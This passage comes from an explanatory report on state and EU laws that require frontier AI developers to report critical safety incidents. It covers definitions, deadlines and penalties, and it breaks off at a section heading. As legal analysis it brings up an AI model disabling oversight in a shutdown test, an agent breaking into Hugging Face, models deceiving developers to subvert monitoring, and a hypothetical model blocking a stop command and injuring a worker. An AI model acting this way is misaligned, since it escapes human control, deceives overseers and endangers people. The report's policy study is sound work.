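# Incident reporting and whistleblower law for AI developers: what must be reported, and the penalties for lying about it

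## Why governments want AI incident reports, and the terms they use

AI incident reporting laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to notify a public authority when a model causes serious harm, or in a few cases when it behaves in a way that makes serious harm more likely. California's requirement took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's begins a year later, Illinois enacted its own in 2026, and the European Union's AI Act contains a comparable one. California's statute also protects some employees who report safety concerns, and it penalises developers for failing to report incidents and for making misleading statements.

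### Who finds out first

A developer trains and tests a model, and often uses it inside the company, before anyone outside can access it. If the model deceives its testers or breaks into a computer during that period, the company's own engineers learn of it first, and outsiders may never learn of it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that reducing the risks requires up-to-date information, and that the organisations building the systems have much of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of a working group that advised California's governor, goes further and says that the leading laboratories possess "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks".

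The company also has reasons to keep a bad discovery to itself. Disclosure can invite lawsuits, frighten customers, show competitors unreleased work and bring in a regulator. The company alone faces these consequences, while most of the benefit of a warning goes to other people. Bommasani and colleagues describe how this problem played out in the tobacco and oil industries. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty, while research they privately funded was confirming the danger. Litigation eventually forced the evidence out, but the main settlement came only in 1998. ExxonMobil's researchers projected the course of global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company kept calling such projections speculative.

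The comparison with tobacco and oil firms has limits. Bommasani and colleagues decline to claim that AI companies share those firms' motives, and AI developers do publish results that embarrass them. OpenAI reported in its documentation for the o1 model that, in a test where the model appeared to face a shutdown, it tried to disable an oversight mechanism 5% of the time. But voluntary disclosure is patchy. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on openness, gave them an average of 31% for disclosure of risk mitigations and 15% for disclosure of their models' effects once in use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed what companies had promised about incidents and found response plans at OpenAI but no information on a reporting framework at Google DeepMind. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*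 (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that after an AI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, five days passed between the platform's disclosure and OpenAI's statement that its own agents were responsible.

The argument for a legal duty to report holds even if developers act in good faith. A voluntary system lets them decide what to disclose and when, even though they stand to lose by disclosing it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, includes a version of this argument in its findings, which state that major developers have voluntarily adopted good practices but not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

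### Three ways a government can learn of an incident

A government can hear of a dangerous event from the company, from someone who works there, or by going to look.

A company report is the most orderly of these. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes it from the information that companies and governments routinely exchange. That exchange is continuous and depends on relationships, while an incident report goes one way, from the company to an authority, and only after a specific event has met criteria set beforehand. The criteria therefore determine which events must be reported, but the company makes the first judgment, because someone there has to decide that an event qualifies before the authority knows about it.

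Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers to retaliate, for instance by firing, against employees who disclose what the company has not. Demand for these protections in AI became visible in 2024, when current and former employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Bommasani and colleagues point out that many existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct. These would not protect an engineer who reports that the company released a dangerous model in breach of its own safety policy, if the release was legal.

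Finally, an attorney general, a regulator or a legislative committee can investigate, with powers to demand documents and testimony. Investigators can uncover facts that the company withheld and that no employee was willing to disclose. But they need a suspicion to start from, and they usually start late, as the tobacco litigation did. One route often leads to another. For example, an employee's tip may prompt an investigation, which then finds that the company should have filed a report months earlier. People may also lie when they answer official questions, which is why the law on lying to regulators is part of the same subject.

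### Incident, hazard and near miss

The most widely used vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They found that definitions of an incident often focus on harm that has happened, harm that might happen, or both.

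An AI incident, in the OECD's definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

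An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and the OECD classifies it as a hazard. A serious incident involves death, serious harm to health or something comparably severe. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

Suppose an AI agent with access to a hospital's network deletes medication records, and a patient gets the wrong dose. That is an incident, and a serious one if the patient dies. If a technician spots the command and cancels it in time, that is a near miss. If the agent has deletion rights that nobody meant to give it but hasn't used them, there is still a hazard, because the OECD's definition of the term covers a system's design and operating context.

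These definitions are very broad. They cover psychological harm, damage to a company's reputation, financial loss, and copyright infringement in the training of an unreleased model. Perset and Aranda meant them as a common language from which each jurisdiction could choose its own scope, and a law that required reports of everything they cover would overwhelm the agency receiving them. Usage also varies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, applies "incident" to events that "did or could have caused harm", so it counts hazards as incidents. The laws use narrower terms. California, New York and Illinois require reports of a "critical safety incident", which in California mostly means an event that has already hurt someone. The European term is "serious incident".

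### Whom California's law covers, and against which risks

New York later adopted several of the definitions in California's SB 53. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to, so its duties can arise well before a release. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

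Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage the most serious risks, and regularly send Cal OES summaries of certain risk assessments. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company with an equally powerful model must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

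Bommasani and colleagues had warned against both of these measures. Computing power is easy to estimate in advance, but they said it predicts risk poorly and should not be used alone. They also said general measures of company size can miss a small firm with an influential model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The legislature combined the two measures and told the state's Department of Technology to review the thresholds every year from 2027.

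Catastrophic risk is the concept that limits the law's reach. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
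- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that was already public in much the same form. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so ten thousand separate frauds of modest size would not amount to a catastrophic risk, whatever their total. The OECD, by contrast, allows for many small incidents to add up to a serious one.

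Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including one it has not released. The statute doesn't define the term, but it defines the opposite, to "deploy", as making a model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. The imbalance of information is greatest for internal use because there are no customers to notice when something goes wrong. For that reason, the confidential summaries that large frontier developers send to Cal OES cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the incident form includes a question about whether an event was associated with it.

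### Civil and criminal penalties

A law can punish a company that hides an incident with civil or criminal penalties. A civil penalty is a sum of money that a public authority recovers through a lawsuit. The authority ordinarily has to show only that the violation was more likely than not, often without proving that anybody meant to deceive, and the company usually pays. Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General may sue, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a false statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A criminal penalty requires a conviction. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for offences of dishonesty, must normally prove that the defendant knew the statement was false, which makes these cases much harder to win. But a court can convict individual executives and engineers as well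 as the company, and can send those individuals to prison.

### From a veto to four laws

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead the working group. Its final report of 17 June 2025 proposed the principle "trust but verify" without endorsing any particular bill. Under this principle, developers design and describe their own safety practices because they know their technology best, and outsiders can check their claims with the help of independent evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports.

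Bommasani and colleagues drew on medicine, aviation and cybersecurity in their discussion of incident reporting. They expected a reporting system to reveal harms regulators had not anticipated and to put little burden on companies, which would have to report only when something had gone wrong. They also acknowledged that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and that reviewing the reports can be expensive. One estimate puts the cost of running the federal scheme for cyber incidents in the billions of dollars over ten years.

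The report recommends criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen dangers, but an over-inclusive list risks "drowning signal in noise". It therefore suggests starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it as evidence accumulates, perhaps by giving an agency the power to do so. SB 53 starts with a tightly defined set, but widening it takes a new act of the legislature because the yearly review of definitions covers who counts as a developer and not what counts as an incident.

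Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, had rebuilt SB 53 around the report within weeks. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the bill would protect contractors as well as employees. Opposition then weakened the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, lists the changes. The bill no longer required independent audits from 2030, protected contractors, or covered some kinds of incident that had not yet caused harm, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Removing the audits and the protection for contractors weakened the "verify" side of the bargain. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

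New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act close to California's SB 53 and gave the state's Department of Financial Services wide power to make rules under it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which requires incident reports and the independent audits that California had dropped. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, treats the New York and Illinois laws as based on SB 53. The European Union legislated separately, through the AI Act of 2024. In August 2026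 the European Commission gained the power to enforce that act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, including by fining them.

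## What must be reported in California, New York and Illinois, and the case for a narrow duty

California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident. California's legislature wrote it for SB 53, and the other two states adopted it verbatim, so in practice a company needs to decide only once whether an event counts. The states differ on how quickly a developer must report and on who receives the report.

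### Four kinds of incident

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the definition in its analysis of SB 53. The same wording appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315. It covers four kinds of event:

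- Weight theft or tampering: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: people lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its own developer, under several further conditions.

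Only deception can be reportable before any harm has occurred.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who obtains them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards. Theft of weights is therefore among the worst security failures for a developer, yet none of the three definitions covers the theft alone. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report until the theft led to an injury. The developer would then have to learn of the injury and trace it to the stolen model, perhaps a year later and in another country.

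For weight theft and loss of control, the definition refers to "bodily injury" without the word "serious", so an injury as minor as a broken finger is enough. Property damage doesn't count for either. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of equipment without hurting anyone, the incident would fall outside both the loss-of-control category and the catastrophic-harm category, which has a $1 billion threshold for property damage.

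The catastrophic-harm category, which covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", is also ambiguous. On the more natural reading, such a risk materialises only when the losses pass the statutory thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But suppose a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's expert-level help and releases it in a railway station, where it kills four people and could have killed hundreds. One could argue that the risk did materialise and merely caused less harm than it might have. The definitions don't settle this, and the company deciding whether to report is better off with the narrower reading.

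The New York and Illinois acts do not define "loss of control." It might mean a model that copies itself to an outside server, or merely an agent that continues after being told to stop. This vagueness will seldom matter as long as a report also requires an injury, but it would matter a great deal if a legislature removed that requirement without defining the phrase.

### Deception of the developer

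The deception category has five elements, and an event must meet all of them:

1. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques.
2. It uses them against its developer. Lying to a customer doesn't qualify.
3. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
5. The manner of the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

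The element about subverting controls excludes much ordinary dishonesty. A coding model that falsely claims to have run tests has deceived the engineers who rely on it, but it has not necessarily tried to defeat their oversight. The words "to subvert" suggest a purpose, and the acts don't explain how to establish a model's purpose. A developer would have to infer it from the model's behavior and any written reasoning it produced.

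The exclusion for evaluations protects developers who test their models for deception. Safety teams deliberately give a model a reason and an opportunity to deceive them, and a team that finds deception this way has done its job. OpenAI's shutdown test of its o1 model, in which the model sometimes tried to disable an oversight mechanism, would fall within the exclusion if the testers designed it to bring out that behaviour. But a developer may still have to report a model that deceptively tampers with its monitoring software during a test of its programming skill, because that test wasn't "designed to elicit this behavior".

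The last element is the hardest to apply. "Materially increased" implies a comparison, but the acts give no baseline, and a catastrophic risk is still a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. If a model hid from its monitors how much computing time it was using, the company could reasonably conclude that this made no mass-casualty event more likely. The same concealment by a model that can break into power grids would be much harder to dismiss. This is the only category that requires no harm, but the developer must still judge whether very large harm has become more likely, and it does so before any official sees the facts.

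Lawyers' summaries of the RAISE Act are unreliable on these details. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, omits the exclusion for evaluations. It also puts the words about materially increased risk in a part of the catastrophic-risk definition where the final act doesn't have them. Another firm, Davis Polk (2026), writes that "large developers" must report incidents, but the final act requires every frontier developer to report them, whatever its revenue.

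### How a report moves through California

SB 53's section on incident reports, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The section doesn't define discovery. An engineer may see a strange log entry on Monday, suspect the model by Thursday and prove the connection three weeks later. A cautious company would count from when the engineer suspected the model, but one that wanted more time could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it had the proof.

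If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This may be the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be Cal OES. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that such authorities can respond faster, and that the developer must still report to Cal OES within the usual 15-day limit.

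The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. The committee gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. If nobody has used the weapon, it hasn't harmed anyone, and the case doesn't fit easily into any of the four categories of critical safety incident. A responsible company would call the authorities anyway, but SB 53 probably wouldn't require it to.

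The reporting form must include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

This short list omits the cause, the number of people affected, the safeguards that failed and the developer's plans to prevent a repetition. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report, but it doesn't have to. Explaining why the event qualifies takes the most thought, because the developer must apply the legal definition to its own facts in writing.

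Cal OES must review every report a developer files, but the reporting section sets no deadline for the review and requires no follow-up. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

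The public cannot obtain the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act. Instead, an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor will give anonymised, combined information about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's online register of agency reports. Readers won't learn which models were involved, as the news site CalMatters points out. There are also few frontier developers, so if only two incidents occurred in a year, almost any useful detail could identify the company. An agency careful about anonymity may therefore publish little more than a count.

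### Reports from the public, and the quarterly summaries

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents confidentially, through a secure portal linked from the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced this design to the governor's working group, which had recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

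The public channel is weaker than the developers' because Cal OES may review reports from the public but has no duty to. The form must also contain the same four items for the public as for developers, including whether the accident came from a model the company was using internally, which an outsider will rarely know. The channel is most likely to help when the harm is visible outside the company, for example when a hospital or a hacked business has its own evidence that a particular model was responsible.

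Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule to Cal OES in writing. They don't depend on an incident, so one could disclose that an unreleased model had learned to evade monitoring even if nobody had been in danger. SB 53 also exempts these summaries from the public records law, and Cal OES must restrict access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

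How much the summaries reveal depends on the developer. The duty covers "any assessment", so it applies only if the developer has made one, and a summary can leave out whatever its author thinks unimportant. A company whose published framework promises frequent assessments of internal use will have more to summarise than one whose framework promises few.

### New York: three days and a reasonable belief

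New York's version was a compromise between Governor Hochul and the legislature. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul first proposed a text almost identical to SB 53, including the 15-day limit and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place. The legislature's bill set a 72-hour limit and also required companies to report threats they believed to be imminent. The compromise kept the 72-hour limit but dropped the duty to report imminent threats.

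Under the final act, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second test is objective, based on what the known facts would lead a reasonable person to believe. A company therefore can't delay its report by declining to reach a conclusion, and it may have to file while it is still investigating.

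The reasonable-belief standard changes when a company must report, but not which events it must report. The company must reasonably believe that a critical safety incident "has occurred", and the incident must still fit one of the four categories. A developer that reasonably believes its model nearly killed someone does not have to report this unless the deception category applies.

The act joins the two starting points for the 72-hour deadline with "or" and doesn't specify that the earlier one governs. A company that had enough facts for a reasonable belief on the 2nd of the month, but didn't make its determination until the 9th, might claim that its 72 hours began on the 9th. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless, but the new regulator could remove the doubt with a rule.

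That regulator is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers. Large frontier developers pay for the office in proportional shares. Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, they must also file a disclosure statement with the office. The statement identifies their major owners and names three contacts, so officials know whom to call when something goes wrong. California has no such register.

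The office can also make rules, and the act lets it require "post-critical safety incident information". It could therefore demand a follow-up report on causes and remedies, which neither the four-item form nor SB 53 provides for. It is much less clear whether the office could extend the duty to events outside the four categories, because the legislature wrote those categories into the act.

New York's rules on sharing are looser than California's. The office may send incident reports and the quarterly summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include another state's regulator. It must consider sending them to New York's Attorney General. It may, but need not, weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, even after the office shares them. The office's first annual report is due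 on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect, and will include any changes to the act that the office recommends.

### Illinois: two recipients

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. New York's takes effect the same day. Illinois's incident duty applies from that date, but its requirements for published frameworks and independent audits begin a year later.

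A developer must report to both the Illinois Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. The Attorney General, who alone can sue over a violation, will therefore receive every incident report directly. In California and New York, the Attorney General may have to wait for another agency to pass a report on.

Illinois requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has occurred. New York's deadline can also run from the company's own determination that an incident has occurred, and it is unclear which starting point governs. Illinois avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the second starting point.

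Illinois's rules for sharing incident reports follow California's. The agency or the Attorney General may send a report to the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the same security and trade-secret risks. The act doesn't expressly permit sharing with regulators in other states, so Illinois officials would need some other legal basis to warn New York about an incident, although New York's office could apparently warn Illinois. The Illinois Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the reports. The state's first annual summary is due by 1 January 2029.

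| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
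| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Officials may share a report with | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, state agencies |
| First annual summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

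All three laws also allow a developer to comply through an equivalent federal reporting rule, if the state has designated one.

### One accident and its deadlines

A hypothetical large frontier developer has staff in California, New York and Illinois who use an unreleased model to run robotic laboratory equipment. On Monday 1 March 2027, a technician orders a robotic arm to stop. It keeps moving and breaks her wrist. Her colleagues assume a switch has failed.

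At 10 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March an engineer reads the logs and finds that the model had blocked the stop command. The company now has good reason to believe that a loss of control caused a bodily injury. An internal investigation confirms it at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 9 March. The reports fall due as follows:

- Illinois: 10 a.m. on Friday 5 March, to both recipients.
- New York: 10 a.m. on Friday 5 March. If the company could count from its own determination, it would have until 10 a.m. on Friday 12 March.
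- California: Wednesday 17 March if the engineer's finding was the discovery, or Wednesday 24 March if the company discovered the incident only when its investigation ended.

Suppose the engineer also sees on 2 March that the model is still controlling two other arms, with people working beside them. That is an imminent risk of serious physical injury, so the company has until 10 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. If the staff had cut the power on Monday, the imminent risk would have ended and only the ordinary deadlines would apply.

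If the company assesses what the accident implies about catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model, it sends each state a summary of that assessment on the next quarterly date. The public may learn something about the accident from the annual summaries due from California and New York on 1 January 2028, but these will not include the name of the company or the model.

Nearly all of these duties would disappear if the technician had pulled her hand away in time, because nobody would have been injured and the loss of control would not be reportable in any of the three states. The deception category might still apply if the model had sent false readings to the company's monitoring software to hide what it was doing. The company would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and for a single robotic arm the company could easily conclude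 that it did not.

### The case for a narrow duty

Defenders of a definition like this one can accept that near misses matter and still argue that a state agency will do more good with a few reports about grave events than with many about minor ones.

The case for a narrow duty rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what society already tolerates from older technologies such as search engines. The governor's working group advised lawmakers to concentrate on it, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used it to defend SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The committee reasoned that a search engine can help someone find out which pathogens are deadliest, but a frontier model might guide that person through making one. Wiener, the bill's author, likewise described its subject as "carefully defined critical safety incidents". On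 this view, older laws and agencies can deal with fraud, defamation and routine software failures, and a new reporting system should cover only the harms they would miss.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a dangerous setting, and he wanted regulation to rest on empirical study of how AI systems develop. A narrow duty triggered by injury fits that demand fairly well, because the state doesn't have to guess which kinds of odd behaviour are early signs of disaster. But Newsom also wrote in his veto message that California could not afford to "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and three of the four categories require a report only after someone has been hurt or enormous damage has been done.

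Without the injury requirement, the definition would cover any unauthorised access to a model's weights, including by an employee who opened a folder she had no permission to see or a contractor whose account stayed active a day too long. Cal OES, which also has to prepare the state for earthquakes and wildfires, would have to review every one of those reports. Requiring an injury reduces the volume by excluding routine security lapses, and the working group's warning that too many reports could obscure the important ones supports that choice.

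It is uncertain how many reports a broader duty would produce. Only companies that train models above the computing threshold must report, and there are few of them. CalMatters reports that Rishi Bommasani's research group at Stanford recently studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly carry out incident reporting. A dozen companies can't produce as many reports as every hospital or bank would, but they could still produce a lot, because each may run thousands of AI agents at once and a loose definition could cover minor misbehaviour by any of them. The risk of overload therefore depends mostly on how a legislature words the duty. A legislature could reduce that risk by excluding trivial events, without necessarily excluding everything short of an injury.

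Low compliance cost is a stronger argument for SB 53 as it stands. A company files a report only if it has an incident, and the report has four items. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the committee in a letter that the bill's requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and that it preferred them to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that without a legal minimum, companies might cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. Anthropic has an interest here, since a law that requires its existing practices costs it less than it costs a company that lacks them. Its letter is evidence that developers could accept SB 53, but it doesn't show that a somewhat wider duty would have been a burden.

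The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, all trade groups, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. They warned that criminals and foreign adversaries would try to obtain the information developers sent to Cal OES, and wrote that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirements could make the public less safe. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors could help someone repeat the method, and a collection of such accounts from every leading developer would be a valuable target for thieves.

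But the trade groups made this argument against the quarterly summaries, which they called unnecessarily frequent, and it is weaker against incident reports. A short and plain statement needn't contain technical instructions, and the state could ask for sensitive details through a more secure channel. SB 53 also kept the quarterly summaries, so Cal OES has to protect confidential information about unreleased models however few incident reports it receives.

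Outsiders can also check more easily whether a developer has complied with a harm-based duty. A broken wrist leaves medical records and a witness. If a developer fails to report one, the Attorney General can show that the injury happened and argue about the cause. It would be far harder to prove that a company should have recognised a "materially increased catastrophic risk" in its own logs, and the company would have written most of the evidence. A harm-based duty also helps companies, because they can tell employees in advance what to escalate. Hochul's complaint that New York's original act lacked specificity reflects this concern, although her final compromise accepted the less certain standard of reasonable belief.

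According to CalMatters, critics object that SB 53's definition of catastrophe leaves out environmental damage, disinformation, and racism and sexism in automated systems. These objections are weaker against the reporting section than against the law as a whole. An emergency services agency is badly placed to assess discrimination, and harm that builds up across millions of decisions has no obvious incident date to report.

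The best defense of the narrow definition is that SB 53 doesn't rely on incident reports alone. The state can learn about a dangerous model from the quarterly summaries before anyone is hurt, and employees and the public have their own ways to raise an alarm. That defense depends largely on the summaries, since they are the only one of these channels that regularly brings the state information from inside the company. They come only from large frontier developers, and they can arrive up to three months after an event, or later if the developer has set a longer schedule. A near miss will appear in them only if the company assessed it as a catastrophic risk and thought it worth including.

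## The case for reporting before anyone is harmed

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law require actual harm. If a model helped to kill more than 50 people, the police, hospitals and press would know about the deaths long before the state's 15-day reporting deadline. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, therefore argue for a wider reporting duty. They say that if developers report only massive damage or loss of life, governments will learn little that they wouldn't have known anyway.

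Officials who know about fifty deaths may not know that a model contributed to them, or whose model it was, so even a report of a catastrophe could contain new information. Minor injuries, such as the technician's broken wrist in the earlier example, would probably never reach a newspaper, and the state would learn of them only from the developer. But all these reports arrive after someone has been harmed, so they can only help prevent the next case.

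Reporting an incident before anyone is harmed could help prevent the first harm. When a model escapes from a sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test it, other developers may be relying on similar software with the same flaw. A prompt warning would let them fix the flaw before their own models found it.

Early reports would also give lawmakers evidence they lack. The International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless rules if they act on thin evidence, but may act too late if they wait for better evidence. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, presented the bill as a response to this dilemma. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted regulation to rest on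 empirical study. Near misses can provide such evidence without anyone being hurt, but a reporting duty that starts with an injury leaves most of them out.

### The definitions in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

California and New York had both passed wider definitions before they settled on the present one. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill known as SB 1047, required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident". This meant an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of these ways:

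- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights"
- the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", including controls on who can modify the model
- unauthorised use of a model "to cause or materially enable critical harm"

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted.

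New York's first version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), listed nearly the same four kinds of event. Both houses passed this version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Such an event was a "safety incident" if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and so was a known case of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by one of the same four types of weapon or by a model doing, without meaningful human intervention, what would be a crime if a person did it.

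Both texts gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, even if no one had been injured. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it had occurred.

### How an increased-risk trigger works

Under either text, a developer would have had to decide whether an event was of a listed kind and whether it bore on the risk of critical harm. The second step would have excluded most trivial events. A contractor whose account stays active a day too long has unauthorised access to the weights, but if he never used it, nobody could seriously claim that a mass-casualty attack had become more likely. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, the risk would clearly have risen, and the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours, whereas now it can wait until someone is injured.

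SB 1047 covered an incident that itself "increases" the risk, while New York's text required only "evidence" of an increased risk. This difference matters for near misses. Suppose a model breaks out of its sandbox and reaches the internet, and engineers shut it down before it does anything there. Under SB 1047, the developer could argue that the escape did not increase the risk. But the escape is good evidence that the model is more capable, or the sandbox weaker, than the developer had thought. If the model was able to do serious damage, New York's wording would probably have covered the escape even though it hurt nobody.

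The obvious objection to both texts is that they are vague. Neither specified how large an increase had to be, or from what starting point, and behaviour "other than at the request of a user" could describe much of what an AI agent does when it chooses its own steps. Suppose the technician in the earlier example had pulled her hand away from the robotic arm in time. Two engineers could disagree in good faith about what the incident meant. One might see a laboratory accident that has nothing to do with mass casualties, while the other might see a model that blocks attempts to stop it, and worry about what it would do with more dangerous equipment.

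The present definition has the same weakness, but only in its deception category, which uses the same kind of test with a higher threshold. A legislature could make the test easier to apply by listing examples and telling developers to report doubtful cases. Doubtful reports would take little work to write under either earlier text. The first RAISE Act required only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short, plain description.

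### What the legislatures removed

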